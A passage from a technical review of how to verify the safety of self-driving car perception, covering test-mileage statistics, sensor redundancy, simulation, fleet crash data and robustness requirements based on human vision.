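Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and the goal at one hundredth of that rate. Under the formula, an assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death. One who is 50% sure needs 273 million, almost the same as RAND's 275 million, and one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

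So the method can cut the test mileage by three-quarters, but only if θ, the assessor's prior confidence, is high. To conclude with 95% probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the assessor must be 90% sure before the road test that it is a hundred times safer. Someone who started out 95% sure would need no road test at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. But Jackson and colleagues argue that a backup needs sophisticated perception of its own to react to every real obstacle without also braking for snowflakes, which makes it about as hard to verify as the system it guards.

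The method also cannot support any claim stronger than the engineering goal, no matter how many miles the car drives. It assumes a constant failure rate, so software changes are as much a problem for it as for the simple rule.

### Testing the component instead of the car

Most road miles contain nothing that could reveal a missed obstacle. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, avoid paying for them by splitting the risk in two:

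collisions per km ≤ obstacles per km × probability of missing an obstacle

How often objects appear in a car's path depends on the road, and how often the system fails to detect them depends on the perception component, so a team can measure the two rates separately. In one example, a car drives along a straight road at constant speed and has to brake for stationary objects, with a target of less than one collision per million kilometres. To demonstrate this, the team only has to show that objects appear less than once per 1,000 km and that the component misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them.

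If the true values are half those limits, the team needs about 15,900 perception samples and 26,500 km of observed road to have an 80% chance of proving each limit, with 90% confidence in the two together. The team would have to drive the whole car 2.3 million km without a collision to prove the same target at the same confidence. The road survey does not need the car, because traffic statistics may already contain the answer.

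In theory, counting encounters instead of kilometres also reduces the testing needed to verify a death rate. If an obstacle appears once per 1,000 km and every miss kills someone, the system must miss no more than 4 obstacles in a million to match a rate of one death per 250 million km. By the 3/r rule, verifying this requires 750,000 encounters, compared with 750 million km of driving.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues call their model greatly simplified. It treats unnecessary braking as harmless, but on a real road this can cause a rear-end collision. The more serious limitation is that the perception samples have to resemble the obstacles the car will meet. The researchers expect real failures to come mainly from complex and rare combinations of circumstances, and concede that for a black-box system, brute-force testing may be the only way to prepare for some of these.

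For a related reason, Gottschalk and colleagues do not leave out images that seem harmless. Fatal crashes of cars on autopilot have begun in situations that a person would have judged safe. Including these images is reasonable if the aim is evidence free of assumptions. For missed pedestrians, though, the relevant encounters are fairly easy to define, and a developer who assumes that only those encounters matter gets a test of manageable size.

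### Redundant sensors

A car with two perception subsystems, such as a camera and a lidar, each with its own network, misses a person only if both subsystems do. If their errors are independent, the probabilities multiply. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, aim for one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers. They estimate that testing this directly would take 30 billion miles, or a billion hours at 30 mph, and the 3/r rule would triple that. With redundant sensing, they expect recorded data on the order of 100,000 hours to be enough. Two independent subsystems that each fail once in about 32,000 hours would fail together once in a billion hours, and by the 3/r rule each needs about 95,000 hours of testing, which is close to their estimate.

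Everything depends on the independence. If two subsystems each fail with probability p and their failures have a correlation of ρ, they fail together with probability

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers on handwritten characters and small photographs, making the networks in each pair as different as they could in training data, architecture and starting weights. The correlation between the two networks' errors stayed close to 0.60. At that correlation, the two subsystems in Mobileye's example would fail together about 19,000 times as often as intended. Even at 0.01, they would fail together over 300 times as often as intended.

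A special loss function reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Simulating different sensors helped more. The researchers showed each network a different two-dimensional view of the same three-dimensional digit, which lowered the correlation, but not enough to achieve the full saving.

These are toy problems, and real sensors differ more than two views of a digit do. Darkness blinds a camera but doesn't affect a lidar. But dense fog degrades both, and an odd object may confuse any network that has never seen one. Two sensors are very likely safer than one, but a developer who wants to multiply their failure rates still has to measure how correlated their failures are in the conditions where both are weak. Showing that rare failures have near-zero correlation takes a great deal of data.

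### Simulation

A simulator can produce a billion miles of driving at low cost and add fog whenever testers need it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the car. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one version of the driving software almost perfectly. Once in 100 million hours, the next version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulator does not model that confusion, the crash will not appear in simulation, and testers cannot detect the omission from the simulator's accuracy on the old version.

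Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' argument concerns driving decisions, to which other road users react. A pedestrian does not react to being misclassified, at least until the error changes how the car moves, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that developers can test sensing on recorded data. For perception, the uncertainty is whether artificial fog affects a network the way real fog does.

Simulation is much more reliable for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur. If a detector misses a child in simulated fog, the team can check that case on a test track without knowing how common such fog is. But a billion simulated miles without a miss support a claim about real roads only to the extent that the simulator resembles them.

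Waymo has used simulation more narrowly, reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replacing one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that people cause, but this method cannot reveal a crash that only a machine would cause, such as the one in Tempe, where the software discarded a woman's tracked path whenever it reclassified her.

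### What the driverless fleets have settled

When Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2021, Waymo had driven about 20 million miles, and RAND's 275 million seemed far off. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports that its cars had crashes causing injury 82% less often than human drivers on surface streets in the same places. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less frequent, with about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93.

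These are a company's figures about itself, although it publishes the underlying data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, has independently examined part of the record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. In Austin, the rate of reportable crashes was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

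The two analyses draw on overlapping crash reports, and both depend on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. They agree closely on injuries. On snow-free city streets where Waymo operates, its cars have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Kalra and Paddock had expected test driving to demonstrate an improvement only for crashes in general, not for injuries. But they assumed a fleet of 100 cars and a 20% reduction, and an 82% reduction takes far fewer miles to prove. The record is also evidence against the most pessimistic view of the long tail of rare situations. Unfamiliar situations on those streets have not produced serious injuries at anything near the human rate, although the cars can request help from remote staff in unclear situations.

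Waymo has driven almost as far as RAND's figure of 275 million miles, but says this is not yet far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, which it does not report as a separate category. RAND's figure requires those miles to be free of deaths, and it is based on a national average that includes motorways and country roads, which Waymo considers the wrong comparison for its cars. One can argue from the fall in serious injuries that a large fall in deaths is likely, because a car that never speeds and has no drunk or distracted driver avoids the leading causes of fatal crashes. But this argument assumes that deaths and serious injuries fall together, and the injury figures would not reveal a rare fault that was nearly always fatal.

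The figures also combine many software releases, because splitting them up would leave too few miles for each. They therefore describe an average over past versions. To show that the next version is safe enough, Waymo relies on a safety case prepared before release. The figures do not extend to other companies, which do not publish their mileage. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS announcement, restricts its results to the vehicles studied and adds that its method of coding crash reports by hand cannot keep up as fleets grow.

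A crash record provides even less evidence about a particular condition. If a person in a wheelchair crosses ahead of a car in fog once per 10 million miles, the whole fleet has encountered about 27 such cases. If it detected the person every time, that would show only that the miss rate is below about one in ten. A car can also fail to detect someone without hitting them, so the absence of crashes does not establish even that limit on the miss rate.

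### What a written requirement changes

Once a developer has specified that the detector must find pedestrians in dense fog, the team can seek out or create those conditions by driving where fog is common, staging scenes on a test track or hiring a fog chamber. To show a miss rate below 1 in 100,000, the team needs 300,000 independent foggy encounters instead of 3 billion images collected at random. Gottschalk and colleagues assume labelling costs of between €0.78 and €22.50 per image, so annotating one image of each encounter would cost between about €230,000 and €6.8 million, which is expensive but possible.

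The requirement reduces the effort of finding evidence but not the amount needed, since the 3/r rule applies to each condition separately. With fifty conditions and the same limit for each, the total is 15 million encounters, and each time the team retrains the network, it has to decide how many of them to run again. Any conditions missing from the list remain untested.

A developer can reduce the total number of test encounters needed by setting looser limits for rarer conditions. If fog accounts for 1 in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, a limit of 1 miss per 100 foggy encounters adds at most one miss per million encounters overall, and 300 foggy encounters without a miss are enough to support that limit. Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the same multiplication, which works if the team knows how common fog is where the car will drive.

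Relying on average risk is harder to defend when the rare cases are a group of people. Wheelchair users may make up a small share of the people a car encounters, so a high miss rate for them would barely raise the average risk, but each wheelchair user would face that miss rate at every crossing.

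## The parts of a testable robustness requirement

Two engineers could test the same detector against the requirement "The component shall detect pedestrians reliably in bad weather" and reach opposite verdicts if one tested it in drizzle with people ten metres away and the other in dense fog with people sixty metres away. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, finds a similar fault with "detect a pedestrian in the road", which doesn't specify what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and level of occlusion the system must detect one, or how many errors in a row the vehicle can tolerate.

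A testable version has seven parts. The table fills them in for one kind of bad weather, fog, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

| Part | Requirement for fog |
|---|---|
| Objects and conditions | People on the roadway or at its edge who are neither riding nor inside a vehicle, including wheelchair users, 10 to 60 m away and at least half visible, on city streets by day |
| Input change | Fog, added to a clear image by a stated formula |
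| Range | Visibility down to 100 m |
| Relation between outputs | A pedestrian detected in the clear image is also detected in the foggy one, with the same label and the same box |
| Measure | Share of the pedestrians detected in clear images that the component loses in the foggy versions |
| Threshold | At most 2% at every tested density of fog |
| Confidence | 95% |

### Objects, conditions and the change to the image

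Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. Under this definition, a woman pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. The definition is unclear about a wheelchair user, since a wheelchair is arguably a vehicle, and about someone waiting at the kerb, so the fog requirement explicitly covers both. Czarnecki and Salay also want a specification to list features that may affect how well a system perceives pedestrians, such as lighting, occlusion and clothing, and to let the required detection distance vary with the driving situation.

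"Bad weather" has to become a transformation, which is a formally defined change to the input image. Rain, snow and fog each need their own. A common formula for fog calculates every pixel of the new image from the old one:

new pixel = t × old pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour, where t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows and β is the density of the fog, so distant objects fade more than near ones. Visibility, as meteorologists usually define it, is about 3/β, so β is 0.03 per metre when visibility is 100 m. A pedestrian 40 m away then keeps 30% of the original contrast, and one 60 m away about 17%. Anyone who has the clear images and the distances can repeat the test. But the formula leaves out droplets on the lens and headlight glare, so passing the test does not prove that the system will perform well in real fog.

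The range also needs a justification, which can come from the densest fog in the ODD or from experiments on how much fog people can see through. The 2% limit applies at every tested density because an average over the whole range would let good results in thin mist offset misses in thick fog.

### Invariant and equivariant outputs

*Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) proposes a form for robustness requirements with three parts: a transformation, a range for its parameters, and a statement of whether each output is invariant or equivariant. An invariant output must stay the same under the transformation, and an equivariant one must change correspondingly.

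One detection can contain both kinds. Suppose a detector draws a box around a pedestrian, and a tester then shifts the picture 50 pixels to the right:

| Output | Original image | Shifted image | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | pedestrian | pedestrian | invariant |
| Box size in pixels | 60 × 160 | 60 × 160 | invariant |
| Top left corner | (400, 300) | (450, 300) | equivariant |

A detector that left the box in its old place would fail, because the old box and the correct one share only 9% of the area they cover together. A box misplaced by 5 pixels would have an overlap of 85%, well above the usual pass mark of 50%. The range ends where the shift pushes the pedestrian out of the picture. Hu and colleagues also require the set of detections to stay the same, so the detector may not lose an object or find a new one.

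Which outputs must change and which must stay the same depends on the transformation. If the image is enlarged, the bounding box must be enlarged too. If the image is mirrored, a pedestrian's label stays the same, but a left-turn sign becomes a right-turn sign, so its label must change. Hu and colleagues add that the outputs must stay the same if people cannot see the change, whereas each kind of visible change needs its own argument.

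As a demonstration, they added noise to a street photograph that, according to a model of human vision, people would not notice. YOLO v4, a leading detector at the time, then mistook a sign for a traffic light. It also found a car that it had missed in the original, which violates the requirement even though it is an improvement. An engineer concerned only about lost objects can instead require that objects detected in the original image still be detected in the altered one, as the fog requirement does.

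### Measure, threshold and confidence

In Hu and colleagues' form of the requirement, a single changed output on a single image is a violation. Every learned component makes some errors, so a usable requirement also needs a measure of those errors and a limit on them.

Suppose two detectors each find 950 of 1,000 pedestrians in clear images and 936 in the foggy versions. In the fog, the first loses 19 of the people it had found and gains 5 that it had missed, while the second loses 64 and gains 50. Recall falls from 95.0% to 93.6% for both, but only the first meets the fog requirement, because it loses 2.0% of its earlier detections and the second loses 6.7%.

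A robustness requirement is not enough on its own, because a detector that never reports anything has no detections to lose and so meets it. A second requirement must limit the miss rate in clear images. If that limit is 5%, the two requirements together cap the miss rate in fog at 5% + 2% × 95% = 6.9%.

The measure must also reflect how the vehicle uses the outputs. If a detector misses a person in 2% of video frames, the misses may be isolated frames, which a car can usually tolerate, or consecutive frames lasting a whole second. Burton therefore suggests limiting successive errors as well as the average error rate.

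The threshold comes from analyzing the hazards and what the rest of the vehicle can tolerate. In some systems it can be loose. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) studies a network that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The paper allows the network to miss the sign in 10% of images because the system bases its decision on twelve images together.

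The confidence determines the size of the test. By the 3/r rule, 150 independent trials without a loss would support the 2% limit with 95% confidence. But a detector with a true loss rate of 1%, which ought to pass, would get through 150 trials without a loss only about 22% of the time. A practical test is therefore larger and permits some losses. Pai uses a formula that bounds the difference between the measured error rate and the true one:

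n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here n is the number of independent images, ε is the largest difference the team will accept, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of exceeding it. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, Pai needs about 26,400 images. He calls this figure pessimistic because the formula doesn't use what is known about the error distribution.

Burton expresses most of these parts as a contract. Whenever the assumptions A about the input hold, the output must satisfy the guarantee G with at least a stated probability:

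P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ acceptance criterion

For fog, A consists of the objects, the conditions and the range, G is the required relation between the outputs, and the acceptance criterion is 98%.

### Accuracy, reliability and resistance to attack

Accuracy is how closely a component's answers match the truth, while robustness is how those answers are affected when the input changes. Reliability is the probability of working correctly over a stated exposure, such as an hour or a journey, so it depends on how often each condition occurs. A detector that always fails in fog can be reliable in a desert city and unreliable on a foggy coast, although its robustness is the same in both places.

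Adversarial perturbations are changes to an input chosen to cause an error. They are usually small, with a fixed limit on how much any pixel can change. Fog alters an image far more, but it is not optimised to cause errors. Good results on adversarial perturbations are therefore weak evidence of robustness to fog, and vice versa.

Some researchers try to prove that a network's answer stays constant throughout a small neighbourhood of each training image. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* explains why such proofs cover hardly any real test images. The neighbourhood must be small enough to exclude adversarial examples, which lie much closer to the training image than ordinary new photographs do. Even if every proof succeeded, nearly all the images a car records would lie outside the proven regions.

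The meaning of "robustness" varies between fields. Burton counts resistance to attack as part of it. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues observe in *CV-HAZOP* that safety engineers use the word for the safe handling of abnormal situations, whereas computer-vision researchers mostly give it a statistical meaning. A requirement that specifies its transformation and range avoids this ambiguity.

### Whether robustness is a separate property

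Pai disputes that robustness needs separate treatment. In his view, failures under disturbed or abnormal inputs stem from an inadequate definition of the ODD and of how often each input occurs within it. Aviation already regards a lack of robustness in conventional software as a fault in the requirements. He proposes to include abnormal and limiting inputs in the domain and to judge the component by one overall error rate, with part of it set aside for robustness failures:

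total error rate = share from robustness failures + share from other unseen inputs

He offers this as a direction for future work and has not yet applied it to his sign detector.

The proposal would stop a team from reporting a good score and treating failures in fog as a separate matter. It also lets engineers reuse the same measures and sample-size formulas. But rare conditions barely affect an overall rate, just as they barely affect an average test score, so a detector that always fails in dense fog could still stay within the robustness share. Burton warns that nobody can fully determine how often each input occurs in a domain as complex as road traffic.

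A good definition also does not guarantee a good component. Even if the ODD describes fog perfectly, a network may fail in it because of pipeline underspecification, which is a problem with the training rather than the definition. Pai's view is more useful for finding gaps in the requirements than for measuring performance in rare conditions, which need their own limits.

### Finding the changes that matter

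A team that writes one requirement per transformation needs a way to find the transformations. Zendel and colleagues adapted hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which safety engineers use to search a system for possible deviations. Analysts divide the system into parts, list each part's parameters, and combine every parameter with each word in a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "part of". They then work out what each combination could mean and what harm it could do.

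In 2015, Zendel and colleagues applied this to the path of light from a scene to an algorithm's answer. They divided the path into seven locations: light sources, the medium, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. One parameter of the medium is transparency, and combining it with "less" suggests fog. Combining "more" with the intensity of a light source gives overexposed objects, and combining "no" with an object's texture gives a blank surface on which an algorithm finds nothing to match. The 52 parameters and 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. The work took a year. It produced 947 entries because one combination can have several meanings.

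They call the entries "visual hazards", meaning difficulties for an algorithm rather than dangerous states of a vehicle. A team therefore has to filter the list for its own task. Six experts did this for stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras. They kept 289 entries, rejected 552, and could not decide on 106 from the test data alone. They then searched three public datasets for the 289. KITTI, a road dataset, had the best coverage, with 76 of them (26%). Many effects of the medium were absent from all three. Each missing entry roughly describes a test image that somebody still has to collect.

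The experts also marked where the difficulties appeared in the images. Across six algorithms and three datasets, the error rate in the marked areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate for whole images. The algorithms are old and KITTI's reference measurements were sparse in those areas, but the result suggests the list identifies real difficulties.

The CV-HAZOP checklist does not supply a range, a threshold or a frequency, and many of its entries are hard to express as a formula. Hu's group annotated a copy of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* to mark the entries that are not safety-related image transformations and those that the group's approach does not cover. The list also depends on what its contributors could imagine. It had grown to over 1,000 entries by the time of Zendel's *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (2023). *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*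 (2022), from the University of York, also builds on HAZOP and discusses sensors other than cameras.

### Partial specification

The fog requirement is a partial specification because it requires only that fog leave the answer unchanged, without defining what a pedestrian looks like.

Salay and Czarnecki proposed this approach in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* because ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assumes complete safety requirements, but rules can only partly describe a category such as "pedestrian". Rules can still state, for example, that a pedestrian is not four metres tall and does not travel 20 metres between two video frames. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) write rules as relations, such as that a pedestrian may have a wheelchair, and use them to decide which images a dataset lacks. Each rule applies to an unlimited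 number of inputs, not just the finite number of examples in a training set.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much a specification is worth. They took the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends, weighted them by the strength of the recommendation, and calculated the share that remains usable:

| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
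| Specification, but engineers cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A specification therefore helps mainly with testing a neural network. The scores assume a complete specification, so a partial one presumably preserves fewer methods. A partial specification can also be too weak. For example, a detector that labels every litter bin a pedestrian could satisfy both the height rule and the speed rule.

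### Requirements across frames

Some conditions apply to a sequence of images. After the Tempe crash, an obvious one was that the software should not keep changing an object's label. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) requires a new object to receive a class within one second and keep it until the object disappears. In Tempe, the software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and was still changing her label at 4.2 seconds, so it had violated this requirement by then. Hard braking at that point could still have stopped the car before it reached her.

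To check such conditions automatically, engineers write them in a temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, give an example for cyclists. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

always, for every object k in frame x: [class(k, x) = cyclist ∧ P(k, x) > 0.7] → for every frame y from x to x + 5: [class(k, y) = cyclist ∧ P(k, y) > 0.6]

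The sign ∧ means "and", the arrow means "implies", and P is the probability that the detector assigns to its label. The formula means that whenever the detector labels an object a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it must keep labelling that object a cyclist, with a probability above 0.6, for the next five frames. The detector SqueezeDet violated this requirement on KITTI when a cyclist vanished from its output for two frames. A relaxed version would also accept a pedestrian detected within 40 pixels of the cyclist's earlier position.

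The check needs no labelled data, because it compares the detector's outputs only with each other. It therefore misses errors the detector makes consistently, such as labelling a pedestrian a cyclist in every frame. It also relies on the tracking software to match each object from one frame to the next.

The older logic TQTL can express conditions on classes and times but not on space. Hekmatnejad and colleagues combined it with a spatial logic, so engineers can also require that objects do not jump across the image between frames, or that every three-dimensional box contains at least one lidar point. One of their examples requires a detected car's box to overlap its earlier position by at least 10% of its area for at least three frames. With these checks, they found inconsistent labels in public driving datasets.

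Because the combined language is more expressive, checking an arbitrary formula in it can take impractically long. The researchers therefore identified a restricted part of the language in which checking time grows at a manageable rate. Their method analyses recordings, while *PerceMon* (2021) is a tool for monitoring a system as it runs.

### Four hard cases

**Changed clothing.** Hu and colleagues leave this open because they know of no formal transformation that changes a pedestrian's clothes. Changing a coat's colour can be expressed as a simple operation on pixels, with colour as the parameter, if a tester has outlined the person. Replacing the coat with a costume also changes the outline, and no single number measures how different a costume is from a coat. An image generator could produce the pictures, but the requirement would still lack a parameter range. The alternative is to list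 kinds of clothing, including the yellow rainwear that one early system had trouble with, and set a maximum miss rate for each. This is a testable accuracy requirement, but it covers only the clothing on the list.

**A shadow over half a person.** The tester selects a region and multiplies its brightness by a factor between 0 and 1, and the label and the box must stay the same. The range is harder to specify than the transformation. Hu and colleagues single out partial shadows because these can destroy some of the structure in an image while people still recognise the object, so a limit based on preserved structure may be too low. Experiments with people can supply a better limit. This case fits the form completely, although a drawn shadow may have harder edges than a real one.

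**An overturned lorry.** The checklist includes objects in unusual orientations, but rotating part of a photograph rarely gives the right picture, because a lorry on its side may show its roof or underside to the camera. With a three-dimensional model, the tester can render the lorry at any roll angle from 0 to 90 degrees. The label should stay the same, while the bounding box should follow the new outline. The requirement can therefore be written for a simulator, and its usefulness depends on how closely the rendered lorry resembles a real one. For safety, it may be enough to require that the component report an obstacle of the right size in the right place, whatever label it assigns.

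**Objects without a class.** If the network has no class for mattresses, a mattress on the road has no correct class, and requiring its class to stay the same is meaningless. Engineers can write a requirement without classes, for instance that every group of lidar points more than 20 cm above the road surface in the car's lane must lie inside some reported object. A spatial logic can express this requirement, and a monitor can check it on any recording. The requirement still doesn't cover objects that return too few lidar points, and tests can include only objects that somebody thought of. Detecting an obstacle may not be enough either. Uber's software had a category for unknown objects and used it for the woman its test car killed in Tempe.

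## Human vision as the standard for tolerated change

A robustness requirement has to state how much change the component must withstand. The fog requirement set that limit at 100 m of visibility without justifying it. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) derives the limit from human performance. Its principle is that a change to an image that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the component's either. If people can still recognise a car through a given amount of frost, a detector that takes over from a driver should too. The human-tolerated range is the range of visual change over which human recognition does not measurably worsen.

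No component can withstand unlimited frost, because eventually too little of the car remains visible. At the other extreme, many researchers had tested only changes that are almost too small to see, which are far milder than real weather. Human performance sets a limit between these extremes that is the same for every component tested.

### Invisible noise and YOLO v4

Hu and colleagues first tried the idea in 2020, using a model of human vision instead of human participants. The model, VSNR (visual signal-to-noise ratio), calculates whether a viewer could notice the difference between two images and returns infinity if not. The researchers added increasingly strong random noise to a street photograph and found that VSNR returned infinity up to a variance of 0.067. They required the detector YOLO v4 to give the same output for all noise up to that limit, but noise with a variance of only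 0.001 caused the errors described earlier, a mislabelled sign and a newly detected car.

A single image can prove a violation of this requirement, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur. The variance limit of 0.067 also looks doubtful. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they do in much image software, that variance shifts a typical pixel by about a quarter of the range from black to white, which most people would notice. YOLO's failure at 0.001 probably still counts as a violation even if the limit is wrong, because the typical shift there is only 3%. Doubt about the limit is a good reason to measure what people can see instead of calculating it.

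### A score for visual change

The settings of a transformation are a poor measure of how much it changes a picture. The same increase in brightness can make objects in a dark photograph easier to see and wash out those in a bright one. The 2022 study therefore replaces the settings with a score, Δv, which runs from 0 to 1:

- Δv = 0 if the change is invisible (VSNR is infinite) or improves the image (VIF is above 1)
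- Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is the amount of information that a viewer could extract from the altered image, divided by the amount in the original, according to a statistical model of natural images and human sight. If frost leaves 29% of the information, Δv is 0.71. Hu, Marsso and colleagues show frost at three values of Δv in a poster for *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They call the change minimal at 0.005 and reasonable at 0.71, while at 0.96 people can no longer recognise the object.

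The score suits noise, blur and changes of brightness, contrast or colour, but not geometric changes such as rotating an object. The researchers began with 50 transformations from two public software collections and kept the 31 that matched an entry in the CV-HAZOP checklist and could vary continuously. From these they chose eight, each matching a different checklist entry.

### Correct answers and stable answers

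The study defines two requirements. Correctness-preservation requires the component to perform at least as well on altered images as on the originals:

m(f, f\*, altered images with Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m(f, f\*, original images)

Here f is the component, f\* gives the correct labels, and m is a measure of performance such as accuracy. The limit t_c is the score up to which people's accuracy holds.

Prediction-preservation requires the component to keep its answers, whether or not they are right:

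s(f, image pairs with Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(f, image pairs with Δv ≤ ε)

Each pair consists of an original image and its altered version, and s is the share of pairs in which the component gives both images the same label. The limit t_p is the score up to which people's answers stay stable. The right-hand side uses only the most mildly altered images, for example the mildest 5%, because keeping every label may be impossible even after a tiny change.

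A component can meet the correctness requirement but fail the stability requirement, or the reverse. If frost makes it miss some cars it had detected but detect as many that it had missed, its accuracy stays the same although its predictions change. A component that repeats all its mistakes can be perfectly stable. Engineers need labelled images to check correctness, but they can check stability on any recording.

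### What people tolerated

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing in the brain. The participant then chose "car" or "not car". For each of the eight transformations, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs from ImageNet. Five people judged each picture, giving 80,000 answers, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

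The researchers sorted the answers by Δv, divided them into intervals and fitted a smooth curve. They then used a statistical test to find the score at which people's accuracy, or the stability of their answers, fell significantly. In a second experiment, they applied four of the transformations to CIFAR-10, a collection of very small, blurry pictures. These are the estimated limits:

| Transformation | ImageNet, t_c | ImageNet, t_p | CIFAR-10, t_c | CIFAR-10, t_p |
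|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| RGB (colour channels) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

For frost on ImageNet, the correctness requirement is therefore that the component's accuracy must not fall when Δv is at most 0.84. People tolerated a great deal of blur and noise but much less random colour change.

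Some of the estimates are probably imprecise. When contrast was altered, people's answers became unstable at 0.28 on ImageNet, long before their accuracy fell at 0.77, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell first. It is hard to see why the order should depend on the dataset.

The limits also depend on the design of the experiment. A statistical test detects a decline only after it has begun, and a larger study would detect it at a smaller change. Viewing time was limited to 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with a network fair, but a driver can usually look for longer and would probably tolerate more change. People would probably tolerate less if they had to name the object instead of answering "car" or "not car".

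To test whether the limits apply to other photographs, the researchers repeated the estimate with two random subsets, each containing 60% of the images. The curves did not differ significantly from the full result for any of the eight transformations. A team can therefore reuse the limits for new images from the same source, but not for images from another source, because the two limits for frost differ (0.84 and 0.61). A carmaker would have to run its own experiment with its camera's images and its task. The viewing takes only about 17 minutes per transformation, for 5,000 judgements of 0.2 seconds each.

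### Thirteen models and a margin of error

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers on the car question, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The researchers were not surprised, because nobody had trained these models on the full human-tolerated range. Over that range, the ImageNet models lost 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model and the transformation, while the CIFAR-10 models lost 0.8 to 8.0 points. In several cases, an ImageNet model's answers were slightly more stable over the whole range than after the mildest changes, which suggests that the stability requirement is achievable.

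The phrase "with 95% confidence" matters here. ResNet50 classified 99.53% of the original images correctly and 99.08% of the noisy ones, a loss of 0.0045. The standard deviation of this estimate was 0.0061. To pass, the loss plus its margin of error had to be zero or less:

0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145

The result is above zero, so the test did not show that ResNet50 complies. The paper concludes that the model does not satisfy the requirement, but the calculation does not support that conclusion. Subtracting the margin instead gives −0.0055, so the data are also compatible with a true loss of zero.

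A larger test or a different analysis might well show a violation. The researchers drew 200 batches of 50 images, and by their description the standard deviation measures how much the batches differ. The average over all 10,000 images is more precise than any single batch's. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives a standard error of about 0.0012, which would make a loss of 0.0045 statistically significant.

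More fundamentally, the requirement is flawed because it allows no loss. With enough data, almost any component will show a tiny loss and fail, and with too little data even a perfect one can't pass. Stating a margin avoids this. If the requirement allowed a loss of two percentage points, ResNet50 would pass on the published figures, because 0.0145 is less than 0.02. Human performance can't determine this margin, which depends on how much error the vehicle can tolerate.

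### How a poor component can pass

Both requirements compare a component with its own performance on clean images, so they demand little of a component that performs poorly on those images. The 2022 paper illustrates its definitions with three photographs, each also shown at two other levels of brightness. ResNet50 correctly classifies one of the three originals and two of the six altered versions. Its accuracy is 33% on both sets, so it meets the correctness requirement. It fails the stability requirement because it keeps its label for only five of the six altered versions, compared with all three of the mildest ones.

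The comparison can also reject the better of two detectors. A detector that finds 99% of cars in clear images and 97% in frost fails, while one that finds 90% in both passes. Hu and colleagues don't present their requirements as sufficient, because they treat reliability as one aspect of correctness. The remedy is to limit errors in clear images separately, as the fog requirement does.

Averaging over the whole range is another weakness. Suppose that a component answers every question correctly over the mildest 99% of the range and half of them correctly over the last 1%. If the test images are spread evenly, its accuracy is

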